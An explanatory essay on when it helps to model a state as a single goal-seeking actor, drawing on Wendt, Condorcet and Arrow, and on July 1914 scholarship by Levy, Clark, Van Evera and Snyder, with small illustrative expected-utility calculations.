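# States as agents: when it helps to model a country as having goals, and when it hides conflict among many actors

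## What it means to say that a state wants something

People who write about world politics often say that a state wants, fears or decides something, as they would of a person. For example, "Beijing wants the summit to affirm its commitment to open trade" appears in *'Speed dating for heads of state'*, published by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA in November 2026, as China prepared to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, traces the idea of a corporate "personality" to the Middle Ages and notes that people in the West did not routinely apply it to states until the eighteenth century. Today realists, liberals, Marxists and feminists in international relations all describe states this way.

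In CNA's sentence, "Beijing" stands for the Chinese government, but a claim about what a government wants can be read in several ways. It may mean that Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, wants the summit to affirm open trade, and that what he wants settles the matter. It may mean that officials with the authority to speak for China have declared this to be their government's position. Chinese officials had said that they wanted the leaders to adopt a joint declaration and a document on an Asia-Pacific free trade area. The sentence may also be a forecast of what Chinese negotiators will do, whatever anyone wants. The boldest reading is that the Chinese state has a desire of its own, over and above the desires of the people in it. One of these readings can easily be true while another is false. Officials can announce an aim that their leader does not hold, and negotiators can follow a policy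 that nobody at the top has thought about for years.

In *Artificial persons and attributed actions*, Fleming (2017) studies how sentences such as "North Korea conducted a nuclear test" work, leaving aside whether states are agents. He starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that a representative's act can count as somebody else's, much as a guardian acts in the name of a child. This explains tests, treaties and declarations of war well, but wants are harder to explain, because an ambassador can sign for China but cannot desire on its behalf. Attribution therefore gives only the aims a state declares, and those may be bluff.

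### The unitary-actor model

The formal version of the forecasting reading is a unitary-actor model, which treats a state as one decision-maker with its own beliefs and goals. The state's goals are a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. Its beliefs are probabilities for whatever it cannot observe, such as another government's resolve. The state chooses the best available act given both. For this to make sense, the ranking must be transitive, meaning that if the state prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

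When the result of an act is uncertain, a bare ranking is too little, and modellers replace it with a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number that also expresses how much better it is than the next. The state picks the act a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(o(a, s))

Here s ranges over the possible situations, p(s) is the probability the state assigns to each, and o(a, s) is the outcome of act a in situation s.

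APEC works by consensus, so a single member can block the summit's declaration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong declaration on free trade is worth 10 to the Chinese government, a vague one 6 and none at all 0. Its negotiators can propose a vague text that everyone will sign or a strong one that the United States will accept with probability p, and there is no time for a second draft. The strong text has an expected utility of 10p and the vague one 6, so the model predicts that they will propose the strong text only if p is above 0.6. A low p would be reasonable, because the previous year's declaration had dropped the customary references to the World Trade Organization.

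An observer who then sees the vague text cannot conclude that Beijing cares little about trade, because a strong desire combined with a pessimistic belief produces the same act as a weak desire. More generally, a single choice is never enough to determine both a state's goals and its beliefs, and an analyst who may adjust both afterwards can make the model fit nearly anything.

### As if, or really?

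Someone who models a state as having goals may be making either of two claims. The more modest is that the state behaves as if it had goals, which is a modelling convenience and implies nothing about what states are. In Wendt's experience, most scholars in the field fall back on this claim when pressed. *Ontological security* theorists, who explain foreign policy by a state's need for a stable sense of itself, do much the same. *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism* calls their usual defence "Friedman-style", after the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. On this defence, treating the state as a person is justified if it yields hypotheses that the evidence supports.

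Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applies a similar test in *Hierarchical Agency* to anything that consists of smaller agents, from firms to states. He would like a mathematics for such layered systems, but admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what makes a group a real agent. He therefore borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is whether attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to the system helps to predict it. An ant colony plausibly passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre does not.

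Alexander Wendt is the best-known defender of the stronger claim that the state really is an agent. He argued in his book *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that states are people too, and his 2004 article defends a deliberately minimal version of the idea. He defines a rational actor as having a unitary identity that persists over time, beliefs about its environment, transitive desires that move it to act, and the ability to choose rationally. Anything with these properties is an intentional system, something that pursues goals. Full personhood would also require being an organism and being conscious. Wendt thinks states are at most "superorganisms", like beehives, and that they have no experiences at all if everything is ultimately physical.

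Wendt's positive argument is one that philosophers of science use about atoms. Theories that assume atoms succeed, and their success would be a miracle if there were no atoms. Theories that assume states are persons also work rather well, so Wendt infers that the term "state person" refers to something real. The argument is only as strong as that success, and part of the success has a simpler explanation. If one man in Beijing wants something and everybody else obeys him, it is no miracle that predictions based on what "Beijing wants" turn out well.

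So more depends on whether one can translate talk about a group's intentions into talk about its members. The philosopher Michael Bratman has the most developed proposal: a group intends something when its members intend it, believe that the others do too, believe that the others believe this of them, and so on. Wendt collects five objections to this kind of reduction:

- It is circular, because the members of a state are its citizens, and nobody is a citizen without a state.
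- A group can intend what none of its members intends. People go along with a policy out of solidarity, under coercion, to avoid a quarrel, or because a decision rule binds them.
- The same group intention can survive a change in who holds it. Wendt's example is the American invasion of Iraq, and he adds that a state can keep its identity through a complete turnover of its population.
- Groups do things that no individual can do alone, such as wage war or impose sanctions. Wendt calls this objection arguably decisive.
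- To intend something one must be able to control it, and individuals do not control what the group does.

A government can be committed to an action that none of its members favours, as in this example, which is similar to what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Three ministers agree to launch a strike if and only if three conditions hold: the enemy is about to attack, a strike would destroy its missiles, and the allies would support it. Each minister doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the strike. But if the cabinet votes on each condition separately and binds itself to what follows from the results, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the government is committed to the strike.

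The last two objections seem weaker than Wendt suggests. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs also do something neither could do alone, but nobody thinks the pair has a mind of its own. The third is the most useful for explaining events because it is testable. If the American intention depended so little on who held it, a different president with different advisers would also have invaded.

Wendt concludes that state intentions depend on individuals but can't be reduced to them. Philosophers call the weaker version of this view supervenience. If the members of two states had identical intentions, the two states would also have the same intentions, but many different patterns of individual intentions can underlie the same state intention.

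Franke and Roos (2010), in *Actor, structure, process*, agree with Wendt that "as if" is an evasion but deny that states act. They follow Colin Wight, who holds that the state is real but not a person, and that its activity is the activity of particular individuals in particular social settings. In their view, only human beings act, and a state is a "structure of corporate practice" that shapes what people can do. When a policy emerges that nobody wanted, Franke and Roos see an unintended consequence of what people did, while Wendt sees an intention of the group. The cabinet example fits their account poorly, because once the ministers have bound themselves, officers and officials will plan the strike, buy what it needs and work around obstacles, which does not look much like an accident. Their account fits much better when two governments drift into an arms build-up that neither chose.

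Lomas (2005), in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, complains that Wendt offers a choice between two false extremes. One is a physicalism that reduces the state to its members, and the other is a thin idea of personhood that leaves out normative criteria and misdescribes human beings. Lomas also doubts that any real state is the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and thinks such a state would be suspect if it existed. Wendt (2005) replies brusquely in *How not to argue against state personhood*. He concedes that states may not be persons, but says nothing in Lomas's critique would help anyone decide, because Lomas has not engaged the central points of the argument. Wendt agrees that much is at stake, including the ability to explain patterns such as balancing, in which states arm or ally against a stronger power. According to Franke and Roos, he also maintains that a collective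 can have intentions that none of its members share.

Wendt has a case on the narrow question of reduction, and Lomas's summary of his own position does not refute it. The doubt about practice is separate and does not depend on metaphysics. Wendt himself ties corporate intention to a centralised authority that can impose binding decisions on the members, and he denies that the European Union has one. Whether a government has such authority on a particular issue at a particular time is a question of fact.

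### Three factions without a common ranking

By Wendt's own account, a rational actor needs transitive desires. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a group can lack them even when every member has them.

Suppose three equally powerful factions govern a state at war, which can escalate, hold its present line or withdraw.

| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
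|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | escalate | hold | withdraw |
| Foreign ministry | hold | withdraw | escalate |
| Finance ministry | withdraw | escalate | hold |

None of these rankings is foolish. The finance ministry would like to stop paying for the war, but if the war must go on, it would rather pay for a quick outcome than for years in the trenches. If the three bodies vote on the options two at a time, the majority's preferences form a cycle. The general staff and the finance ministry prefer escalating to holding, the general staff and the foreign ministry prefer holding to withdrawing, and the two ministries prefer withdrawing to escalating.

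If a state prefers escalating to holding, holding to withdrawing, and withdrawing to escalating, no utility function can describe its preferences. The function would have to satisfy u(escalate) > u(hold) > u(withdraw) > u(escalate), which is impossible because u(escalate) cannot be greater than itself.

The state's action then depends on the order of the votes. If the cabinet first votes between escalating and holding, then puts the winner against withdrawing, it withdraws. If it starts with holding against withdrawing, it escalates. If it starts with withdrawing against escalating, it holds. Whoever sets the agenda therefore chooses the policy. A foreign analyst who infers what the state wants from the result will report a different national goal under each order, even though the three factions and their rankings are the same.

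Governments seldom take formal votes on pairs of options, but no other procedure avoids the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must make one member a dictator, sometimes override a unanimous preference, or let the collective choice between two options depend on how people rank a third.

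Such cycles need not be common. With three factions and three options, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, about 5.6 per cent. The share grows with the number of options, but actual factions do not rank options at random. Either of two conditions rules out a cycle. One is that a single ruler decides, so the state's ranking is the ruler's. The other is that the factions' rankings line up along one scale, so that each faction has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Here the natural scale runs from escalating through holding to withdrawing, and the finance ministry breaks the pattern by putting the middle option last. If it instead ranked the options withdraw, hold, escalate, the collective ranking would be hold, withdraw, escalate, which is the foreign ministry's ranking. A state whose factions disagree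 along one dimension behaves as if it had the goals of the faction in the middle, a result that the economist Duncan Black worked out in the 1940s. The unitary-actor model can therefore work well for a divided government, though the state's apparent goals will shift when the middle faction changes.

Even without voting, each member of a group can have a purpose while the group has none. In a review of Kulveit's post, a reader offers a small model in which a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and some utility function make it the single best choice available. Two players each pick heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. Flipping can be the single best choice for one player, for instance if she thinks her opponent would guess any fixed pick. But when both players flip, no beliefs and utility function for the pair can make that their single best choice. The two flips spread the result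 evenly over four combinations, and the average value of the four can't exceed the value of the best one, so some fixed pair of picks would do at least as well.

### What states do to one another

Even two unitary states, with no internal conflict, can end up with an outcome that neither wanted. The usual reason is anarchy, which in international relations doesn't mean disorder, only that no authority above states can enforce their promises. Anarchy leads to the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950 for a situation in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so both arm.

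A military build-up does not prove that a state wants to dominate others, because states that would prefer mutual restraint may still arm out of mistrust. Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2, and restraint while the other arms at 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from arming, so restraint is the better choice only if p exceeds two thirds. If each government thinks the other has a sixty per cent chance of holding back, both arm, and each then has new evidence that its suspicion was right. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and offensive and defensive weapons look alike.

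Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), sorted explanations of war into three kinds: those that start from the nature or ambitions of individuals, from the internal organisation of states, or from the anarchic system of states. Two years later, J. David Singer named the choice among levels the level-of-analysis problem. He warned that working at the system level encourages scholars to treat all states as alike inside, while working at the national level encourages them to exaggerate the differences. The unitary-actor model suits the system level best because it leaves out domestic politics, so scholars can examine what the situation alone would make any government do. Much of the theory of war builds on this model, including the bargaining model, which is used to explain why two sides fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war.

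### Explanations without national goals

Four rival accounts give national goals little or no work to do.

- Bilateral hostility: the cause lies in the dyad, a pair of states studied together, whose record of past quarrels makes the next dispute more likely to turn violent.
- Unstable dynamics: in an action–reaction model each side's arming depends on the other's arming and not on a stated goal, and such a system may escalate without limit or show chaos, in which fixed rules turn tiny differences at the start into large ones later.
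- Technology: the offence–defence balance, how easy attack is compared with defence given the technology of the time, pushes governments with quite different aims towards the same behaviour.
- Many actors: the outcome results from the separate aims of leaders, ministries, firms and armed groups, as in two of the three models that Graham Allison applied to the Cuban missile crisis.

A first test for choosing between these accounts and the unitary-actor model in a particular case is whether the model predicts the state's choice. The analyst has to establish the state's ranking of outcomes and its beliefs from evidence that predates the decision, such as earlier conduct, internal documents or costly preparations. Otherwise the model will fit whatever happened. The model also has to rule out some choices. "The state wanted security" is compatible with attacking, arming, allying and giving in,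 so none of those choices would be evidence for the model.

Wendt's point about Iraq can be turned into a test by asking whether another leader or faction would have chosen differently. If every serious contender for power would have done the same in the same position, it makes sense to attribute the choice to the state or its situation. But if a rival who nearly held the office had argued for the opposite course, the goal belonged to a person or a party. The evidence is always indirect because we can't rerun the crisis, though it is best where records preserve a real dispute among people who had the same information.

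A government can have a clear and stable ranking of outcomes without controlling whether shooting starts, because a local commander, a militia or an ally can open fire without permission. The model may then describe the government correctly but explain little about the war. Wendt himself gives the extreme example of Somalia, which he described in 2004 as a failed state that other governments recognised as sovereign although it did not control its own territory. A claim about what Somalia wanted could at most describe its diplomats' instructions.

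## July 1914: did any government want the war it got?

The First World War grew out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and within six weeks Russia, Germany, France and Britain were fighting too. These governments firmly controlled their armies. No militia or local commander started the shooting without permission, so someone in a capital decided on each step. Historians still disagree about whether any state wanted the war that those decisions produced.

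### From Sarajevo to the British declaration of war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Officers of Serbian military intelligence had helped arm the assassins, though probably not on the orders of the Serbian prime minister, Nikola Pašić. In Vienna the foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, and the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted a war to end Serbia's hold on the loyalty of the empire's own Serbs and Croats. But the emperor, Franz Joseph, wanted to wait for the investigation, the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war, and nobody was willing to face Russia, Serbia's protector, without German help.

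Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised that help on 5 and 6 July, in what historians call the blank cheque. Tisza gave way on 14 July, once his colleagues had agreed to annex no Serbian land beyond small border changes. The Austrians waited nine more days because many of their soldiers were on leave for the harvest, and because Berchtold wanted the French president, Raymond Poincaré, and prime minister, René Viviani, to finish a visit to St Petersburg before he acted. On 23 July he sent Serbia an ultimatum that he expected it to reject. Pašić accepted most of the terms, but evaded the demand that Austrian officials take part in the inquiry in Serbia.

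Tsar Nicholas II authorised the first military preparations on 25 July. The next day the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a four-power conference, which the Austrian and German governments refused. Berchtold got his declaration of war on 28 July, although Conrad's army could not invade for another two weeks. Austrian guns began shelling Belgrade on 29 July.

On 29 July the tsar ordered the whole army to mobilise, then cancelled the order and mobilised against Austria-Hungary alone. The same day, Grey warned the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain could not stand aside if France was drawn in. Bethmann spent that night urging Berchtold to accept mediation. On 30 July the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and the generals persuaded the tsar to mobilise the whole army after all. Bethmann agreed to German mobilisation once this was confirmed around noon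 on the 31st, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Poincaré and Viviani had been away from Paris for much of the crisis and had little influence on it, but they would not risk losing the alliance with Russia. On 4 August German troops entered Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839, and the British cabinet went to war that evening after a week of argument. According to Herwig's *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (2011), the people who made these choices in every capital recognised the hazards.

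### Six rankings of four outcomes

The German historian Fritz Fischer gave the best-known explanation in terms of goals, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (published in German in 1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969). He argued that German leaders preferred a European war to peace. They expected Russia to be too strong for them by 1917, when its new railways and a programme to enlarge its army by 40 per cent would be complete. They also thought a victory would protect the ruling elites against the growing Social Democratic Party.

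Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collects many remarks that support Fischer's argument. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, called war unavoidable and added "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 for a policy that would provoke a war soon. These remarks are strong evidence of what the army's leaders wanted, but Fischer also needs to show that the government agreed with them. Jagow wrote on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shirk one if it came.

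The American political scientist Jack Levy put the dispute into a form in which the rival answers can be compared. He did so first in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990) and again in a chapter of Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*. He distinguishes four ways in which the crisis could have ended:

- a negotiated peace, in which Serbia makes large but not unconditional concessions;
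- a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia;
- a continental war, in which Russia, Germany and France join in;
- a world war, in which Britain does too.

He then ranks the four by each government's preferences, using those of its central decision-makers, and notes where people in the same capital disagreed.

| Government | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | local war | continental war | negotiated peace | world war |
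| Germany | local war | continental war | negotiated peace | world war |
| Russia | negotiated peace | world war | continental war | local war |
| Serbia | negotiated peace | world war | continental war | local war |
| France | negotiated peace | local war | world war | continental war |
| Britain | negotiated peace | local war | unsettled | unsettled |

On Levy's account, all six governments preferred a negotiated peace to a world war, so none of them wanted the war it got. Two of them, however, preferred a smaller war against Russia and France to a negotiated peace.

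Most steps of the crisis follow from the table. Austrian leaders attacked because they preferred both smaller wars to a settlement. Russian leaders joined because they preferred any larger war to letting Serbia be crushed. The French had no quarrel in the Balkans, but they feared losing their main ally more than fighting beside it. Old hatred of Germany played a limited part. Almost nobody in France sought a war to recover Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871, as the historian Michael Neiberg says in the Carnegie Council's *Dance of the Furies*.

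The table also contains a puzzle. If Russia was sure to come in, the local war that German leaders liked best was never available. Why did they back Austria-Hungary? The answer has to lie in their beliefs, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the German government values a local war at 10, a continental war at 6, a negotiated peace at 4 and a world war at −20. It thinks that Russia will stay out with probability q and that, if Russia comes in, Britain will stay out with probability r. The expected utility of backing Austria-Hungary is then:

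EU = 10q + (1 − q) · [6r − 20(1 − r)]

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, this comes to 6.7, which is better than the 4 from a settlement. If the government learns that Britain will probably fight, r falls to 0.2 and the value drops to −2.4. If it learns instead that Russia is certain to fight, while r stays at 0.9, the value drops to 3.4. Either piece of news is enough to make it choose the settlement instead.

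News of the Russian mobilisation and of Grey's warning reached Berlin on 29 July, and Bethmann reversed course that night. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attributes this to the mobilisation, and Levy to the warning. Levy's evidence is the order and tone of Bethmann's telegrams to Vienna. After the Russian news, Bethmann wrote that the mobilisation was far from meaning war, and he kept trying to put the blame for any conflict on Russia. He dropped that concern and hinted that Germany might abandon its ally only after the news from London. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, thinks that Bethmann was bent on war and only pretending to plead for restraint. If so, it is odd that he stopped trying to shift the blame at that moment.

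Levy seems to be right about the telegrams, but they don't support his view over Fischer's. If the continental war is worth 10 and the local war 6, as in Fischer's ranking, the Russian news alone raises the value of backing Austria-Hungary from 6.5 to 7, while the British warning lowers it to −4. A government with Fischer's ranking would therefore have panicked on the same night over the same report from London.

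Telling the two rankings apart requires knowing whether German leaders hoped Russia would stay out. Levy points out that they pressed Vienna to move fast and warned Russia to stay out, and that Bethmann expected a local war to split the Entente, the loose alliance of Russia, France and Britain. But on 8 July Bethmann described the assassination as an opportunity either for a victorious war or for a crisis that might split the Entente, which suggests he would have accepted either. The evidence does rule out an old view that German leaders preferred a settlement and blundered into war, because leaders with that preference would not have hurried the Austrians and obstructed Grey's mediation.

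### Britain had not made up its mind

In Levy's table, the British government has no settled preference between a continental war and a world war. Grey thought that Britain would have to fight if Germany attacked France. About three quarters of the Liberal ministers opposed doing so, and on 27 July five of them threatened to resign if the cabinet decided to intervene. As late as 1 August, the cabinet refused to send an army to the continent. Germany's invasion of Belgium gave the radicals a moral reason to fight, which arguments about the balance of power had not.

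So German policy depended on predicting a choice that the British had not yet made. French and Russian officials badly wanted Britain to join them but were no surer what it would do, and the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, did not count on British troops in his war plan. This suggests that wishful thinking was only part of the German mistake. Levy thinks that an informal warning like the one of 29 July would have preserved the peace for a while if Grey had given it before Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, or perhaps even as late as the 27th. But Grey feared that an early promise of support would embolden Russia, and Winston Churchill, then a member of the cabinet, was certain that a formal ultimatum to Germany would have broken up the cabinet.

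The unitary-actor model assumes that Britain had a ranking of outcomes for German leaders to estimate, but it had none until the first days of August because its ministers disagreed. This is a serious limit on the model, because German leaders' belief about Britain did most to start the war. Lebow (2014) argues in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?* that leaders on all sides tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves, everyone else's freedom and their own ability to control risks. If that is right, we can't assume that they estimated probabilities sensibly, even where we know what they wanted.

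### Who ruled in Berlin?

In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark focuses on the many decision-makers. He asks how the war came about before asking why, and finds that in most capitals power over foreign policy kept moving among monarchs, ministers, ambassadors and generals. Foreign governments often could not tell who would prevail. Clark refuses to look for a single culprit, and thinks the leaders of several powers took risks without grasping how terrible the result would be.

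Germany's conduct in the last week of July fits this description well. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's reply and decided that there was no longer any reason for war. He wanted the Austrians to occupy Belgrade and stop there while the powers negotiated, an idea known as "Halt in Belgrade". Bethmann delayed the proposal for twelve hours and left out the Kaiser's view that war was no longer necessary. He also told his ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to restrain Austria-Hungary.

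Two days later Bethmann was the one who wanted restraint. While he pressed Berchtold to accept a halt in Belgrade, Moltke urged Conrad to go ahead with mobilisation and warned him that every hour of delay made matters worse. The Austrians asked themselves whether Bethmann or Moltke ruled in Berlin.

The two messages may not have changed anything. Berchtold had already told Tschirschky that it was too late to change course, and according to the historian Gerhard Ritter, Moltke's telegram arrived only after Vienna had decided on general mobilisation. Other historians suspect that Moltke had the Kaiser's approval. Bethmann's own weakness may have mattered more, since he never threatened to withdraw German support. Levy thinks such a threat would probably have worked, because the Austrians could not face Russia and Serbia alone and Tisza might have used it as an excuse to back out. By the evening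 of 30 July, Bethmann had given up trying to restrain Vienna.

Clark's approach explains much that a table of rankings cannot, such as why Vienna took a month to act and why London stayed silent. A quick strike while Europe was still outraged by the murder might have kept the war local, but Tisza alone delayed action for more than a week, until his colleagues accepted his terms on annexation, which he hoped would reassure the tsar and keep Russia out. The approach is less useful for explaining decisions that nearly everyone in a capital supported. The Kaiser, the chancellor and the generals all backed the blank cheque, and historians who follow Fischer object that an account in which everyone stumbles into war gives the cheque too little weight.

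### Railways and the cult of the offensive

By 1914 new technology had given defenders a large advantage. Machine guns, repeating rifles and barbed wire inflicted heavy casualties on troops crossing open ground, and defenders could bring up reserves by rail. But European soldiers believed that attackers had the advantage. Van Evera calls this belief the cult of the offensive and argues that it was a principal cause of the war.

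Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme commander of the Allied armies, offered a proof that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. The arithmetic is correct, but the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and they must do so while walking upright towards men in trenches.

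Van Evera argues that false beliefs of this kind made every other danger worse. If attack is easy, a small lead in numbers or time can win a lot of territory, so a government gains more by moving first. Joffre told the French cabinet that each day of delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory. Van Evera estimates that a government could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first, based on when each side detected the other's measures. Many leaders thought even so small a lead was enough to decide a war, and both Russia and France tried to keep some of their preparations secret.

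The same belief in the strength of attack made the future look more frightening. German leaders worried about Russia's growth because they thought a larger Russian army could overrun them. If they had understood how strong the defence was, they would have had much less reason to fight in 1914 to avoid fighting in 1917. The fears on each side also fed the security dilemma, since most of the armies had plans only for attack.

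Germany's war plan made its mobilisation especially dangerous. The Schlieffen Plan called for a quick victory over France before the slower Russian army was ready. The route ran through Belgium, and the troops needed the railway junction at Liège with its bridges and tunnels undamaged. They therefore had to attack in the first days of mobilisation, before the Belgians could prepare. Other armies could mobilise and still leave time for talks, but German mobilisation meant war. Levy says that Chancellor Bethmann knew of the plan to seize Liège but learned only on 31 July that the invasion must begin on the third day of mobilisation. Van Evera thinks Bethmann did not know about the attack on Liège at all. On either account, he had been trying to keep Britain neutral while the army was committed to invading Belgium, the act most likely to bring Britain into the war.

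Railway timetables constrained governments but still left them choices, as the Russian case shows. Russian generals told Sazonov that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the railways and make a full one impossible for some time, so the tsar had to choose between full mobilisation and none. But he didn't have to choose on 30 July. The Austrians could not invade Serbia before 12 August, and twelve of their divisions could go to either front but could not easily move once they had gone to one. Each day that Russia waited, more of those divisions would have been committed against Serbia, leaving Austria-Hungary weaker in the east. Russian leaders hurried because they had not understood their enemy's railway problem, and because many of them had concluded that war was coming anyway.

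Sazonov had not understood his own side's plans much better. Until late in the crisis he thought partial mobilisation was a threat he could control. Jagow indirectly encouraged this belief by assuring the British and French ambassadors on 27 July that Germany would not mobilise if Russia mobilised only in the south.

A political order could override even the German plan, though this one lasted only an evening. On 1 August Lichnowsky mistakenly reported that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser, with Bethmann's support, wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke objected that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, but the Kaiser overruled him until a correction arrived from London. Levy concludes that the mobilisation plans added to the pressure but were not the main cause of the war. Governments and general staffs had drawn them up years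 earlier, based on alliances and strategic ideas that themselves need explaining.

### Did German planners expect a short war?

Keir Lieber, another American political scientist, disputes Van Evera's view that German leaders went to war under an illusion. In *The New History of World War I* (2007), he uses newly available evidence to argue that they provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He also denies that they had a bold plan for quick victory, lost control of events or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. If Lieber is right, the unitary-actor model fits Germany far better than most scholars had thought, and technology explains rather little about why the war began.

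Jack Snyder had traced the offensive war plans of 1914 to the interests and habits of general staffs. He replied to Lieber in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. Some of the older evidence counts against Lieber. Bethmann spoke of a "brief storm", and the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported during the crisis that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. The Kaiser's promise that departing troops would be home before the leaves fell is weaker evidence, because a commander would not tell his soldiers that they would be away for years. Someone could also expect to beat France in four weeks and still foresee a long war against Russia or Britain.

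The cult of the offensive also does not depend on the belief that wars will be short. A planner can expect years of fighting and still think that the side which attacks first will hold better ground and more factories when the front stops moving. Lieber's thesis is weakest at explaining Bethmann's behaviour on the night of 29 July. A man who had knowingly chosen a long war for mastery of Europe should not have been so shaken to learn that Britain would probably join it. Moltke would have been less surprised, since he had written in 1913 that Britain would fight to stop Germany dominating the continent. The claim that German leaders knowingly chose a long war may therefore be true of some of the soldiers but not of the chancellor.

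Lieber and Van Evera disagree less than they appear to about how much fear of the enemy moving first mattered. Van Evera finds that planners in Berlin worried less about secret mobilisation than the Russians and French did, and calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure". The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was content for Germany to mobilise two or three days after Russia.

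### A fleet, a tariff and a war plan

By 1914 German leaders felt encircled, largely because of Germany's own policies. A sensible state with one set of goals would hardly have chosen to antagonise Britain, Russia and France together. Snyder's explanation in *Myths of Empire* (1991) is that overexpansion hurts society as a whole but can benefit narrow groups. These groups get their way by logrolling, in which each accepts the others' projects in return for its own.

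In Germany the Junkers, the great landowners of the east, got tariffs on imported grain, which angered Russia because it depended on grain exports. Heavy industry and the navy got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The army was left free to plan a decisive offensive, and its plan meant that almost any war would become a war with most of Europe. Together these policies made Germany several enemies at once, which no group had set out to do.

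Two factions can both gain from a bargain that harms the country. In an invented example, each project gives its sponsor 5, while the other faction loses 3 and everyone else loses 4.

| | Fleet | Tariff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Landowners | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Everyone else | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Neither project could pass with only its own faction's support. If the two factions support each other's projects, both pass and each faction gains 2, but the rest of the country loses 8, so the total is −4. The landowners would prefer the tariff without the fleet, and the industrialists would prefer the fleet without the tariff. A foreign observer who sees both policies might infer that the state wants sea power and hostility with Russia, though nobody in the example has both as goals.

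The example supports Snyder's argument less well when the army joins with its own project. With the same numbers, each faction now gains 5 and loses 3 twice, for a net of −1, so the bargain fails. In general, if n factions each gain b from their own project and lose c from each of the others, each nets b − (n − 1)c. Three factions with b = 5 will trade only if c is below 2.5. So a three-way bargain requires that most of the damage falls on outsiders, or that the factions underestimate their own share of it.

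Snyder's theory includes a reason for such underestimates. The coalition has to win public support for its projects, so it spreads myths about how expansion will make the country safe. These myths can then restrict the government's choices. Bethmann complained in 1909 that one could not conduct a foreign policy with "these idiots", the nationalist agitators of the Pan-German movement. An admiral close to the Kaiser later attributed the bellicose policy of July 1914 partly to pressure from a public that such agitators had stirred up. Van Evera quotes both men, though politicians and officers have an obvious motive to blame public opinion for a lost war.

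Logrolling explains why Germany had such an odd mixture of enemies and why its army planned without the diplomats. In 1912, for example, Jagow asked for a review of the march through Belgium, and Moltke refused. But logrolling explains almost nothing about the blank cheque. The naval quarrel with Britain had also cooled by July 1914. Grey thought relations with Germany had improved over the previous three years, which was one reason he was slow to threaten it that month.

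### Why the war came in 1914

The great powers already had fleets, tariffs, alliances and offensive war plans before 1914, yet they came through crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 without fighting one another. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, conclude that slow-changing causes cannot explain why the 1914 crisis ended in war. They attribute the difference partly to a shift in the balance of power in the Balkans, which changed the great powers' calculations.

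Lebow goes further in his chapter of Goertz and Levy. He thinks Germany's fear of Russia, Austria-Hungary's internal troubles, and Russia's domestic crisis and recent humiliations were largely separate developments that happened to make war attractive or acceptable at the same time. The opportunity would have lasted about two years, because by 1917 Russia's new railways would have made the Schlieffen Plan hopeless and forced the German army to prepare for defence. Franz Ferdinand would probably have survived his visit if the procession had kept to its planned route.

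Levy accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. German leaders also knew that their chances would be gone by 1917, so he expects they would have found another occasion for war before then. His argument assumes that Germany's goals were stable. If he is right, the assassination affected little more than the date of the war, whereas Lebow thinks that without it such a war might never have happened.

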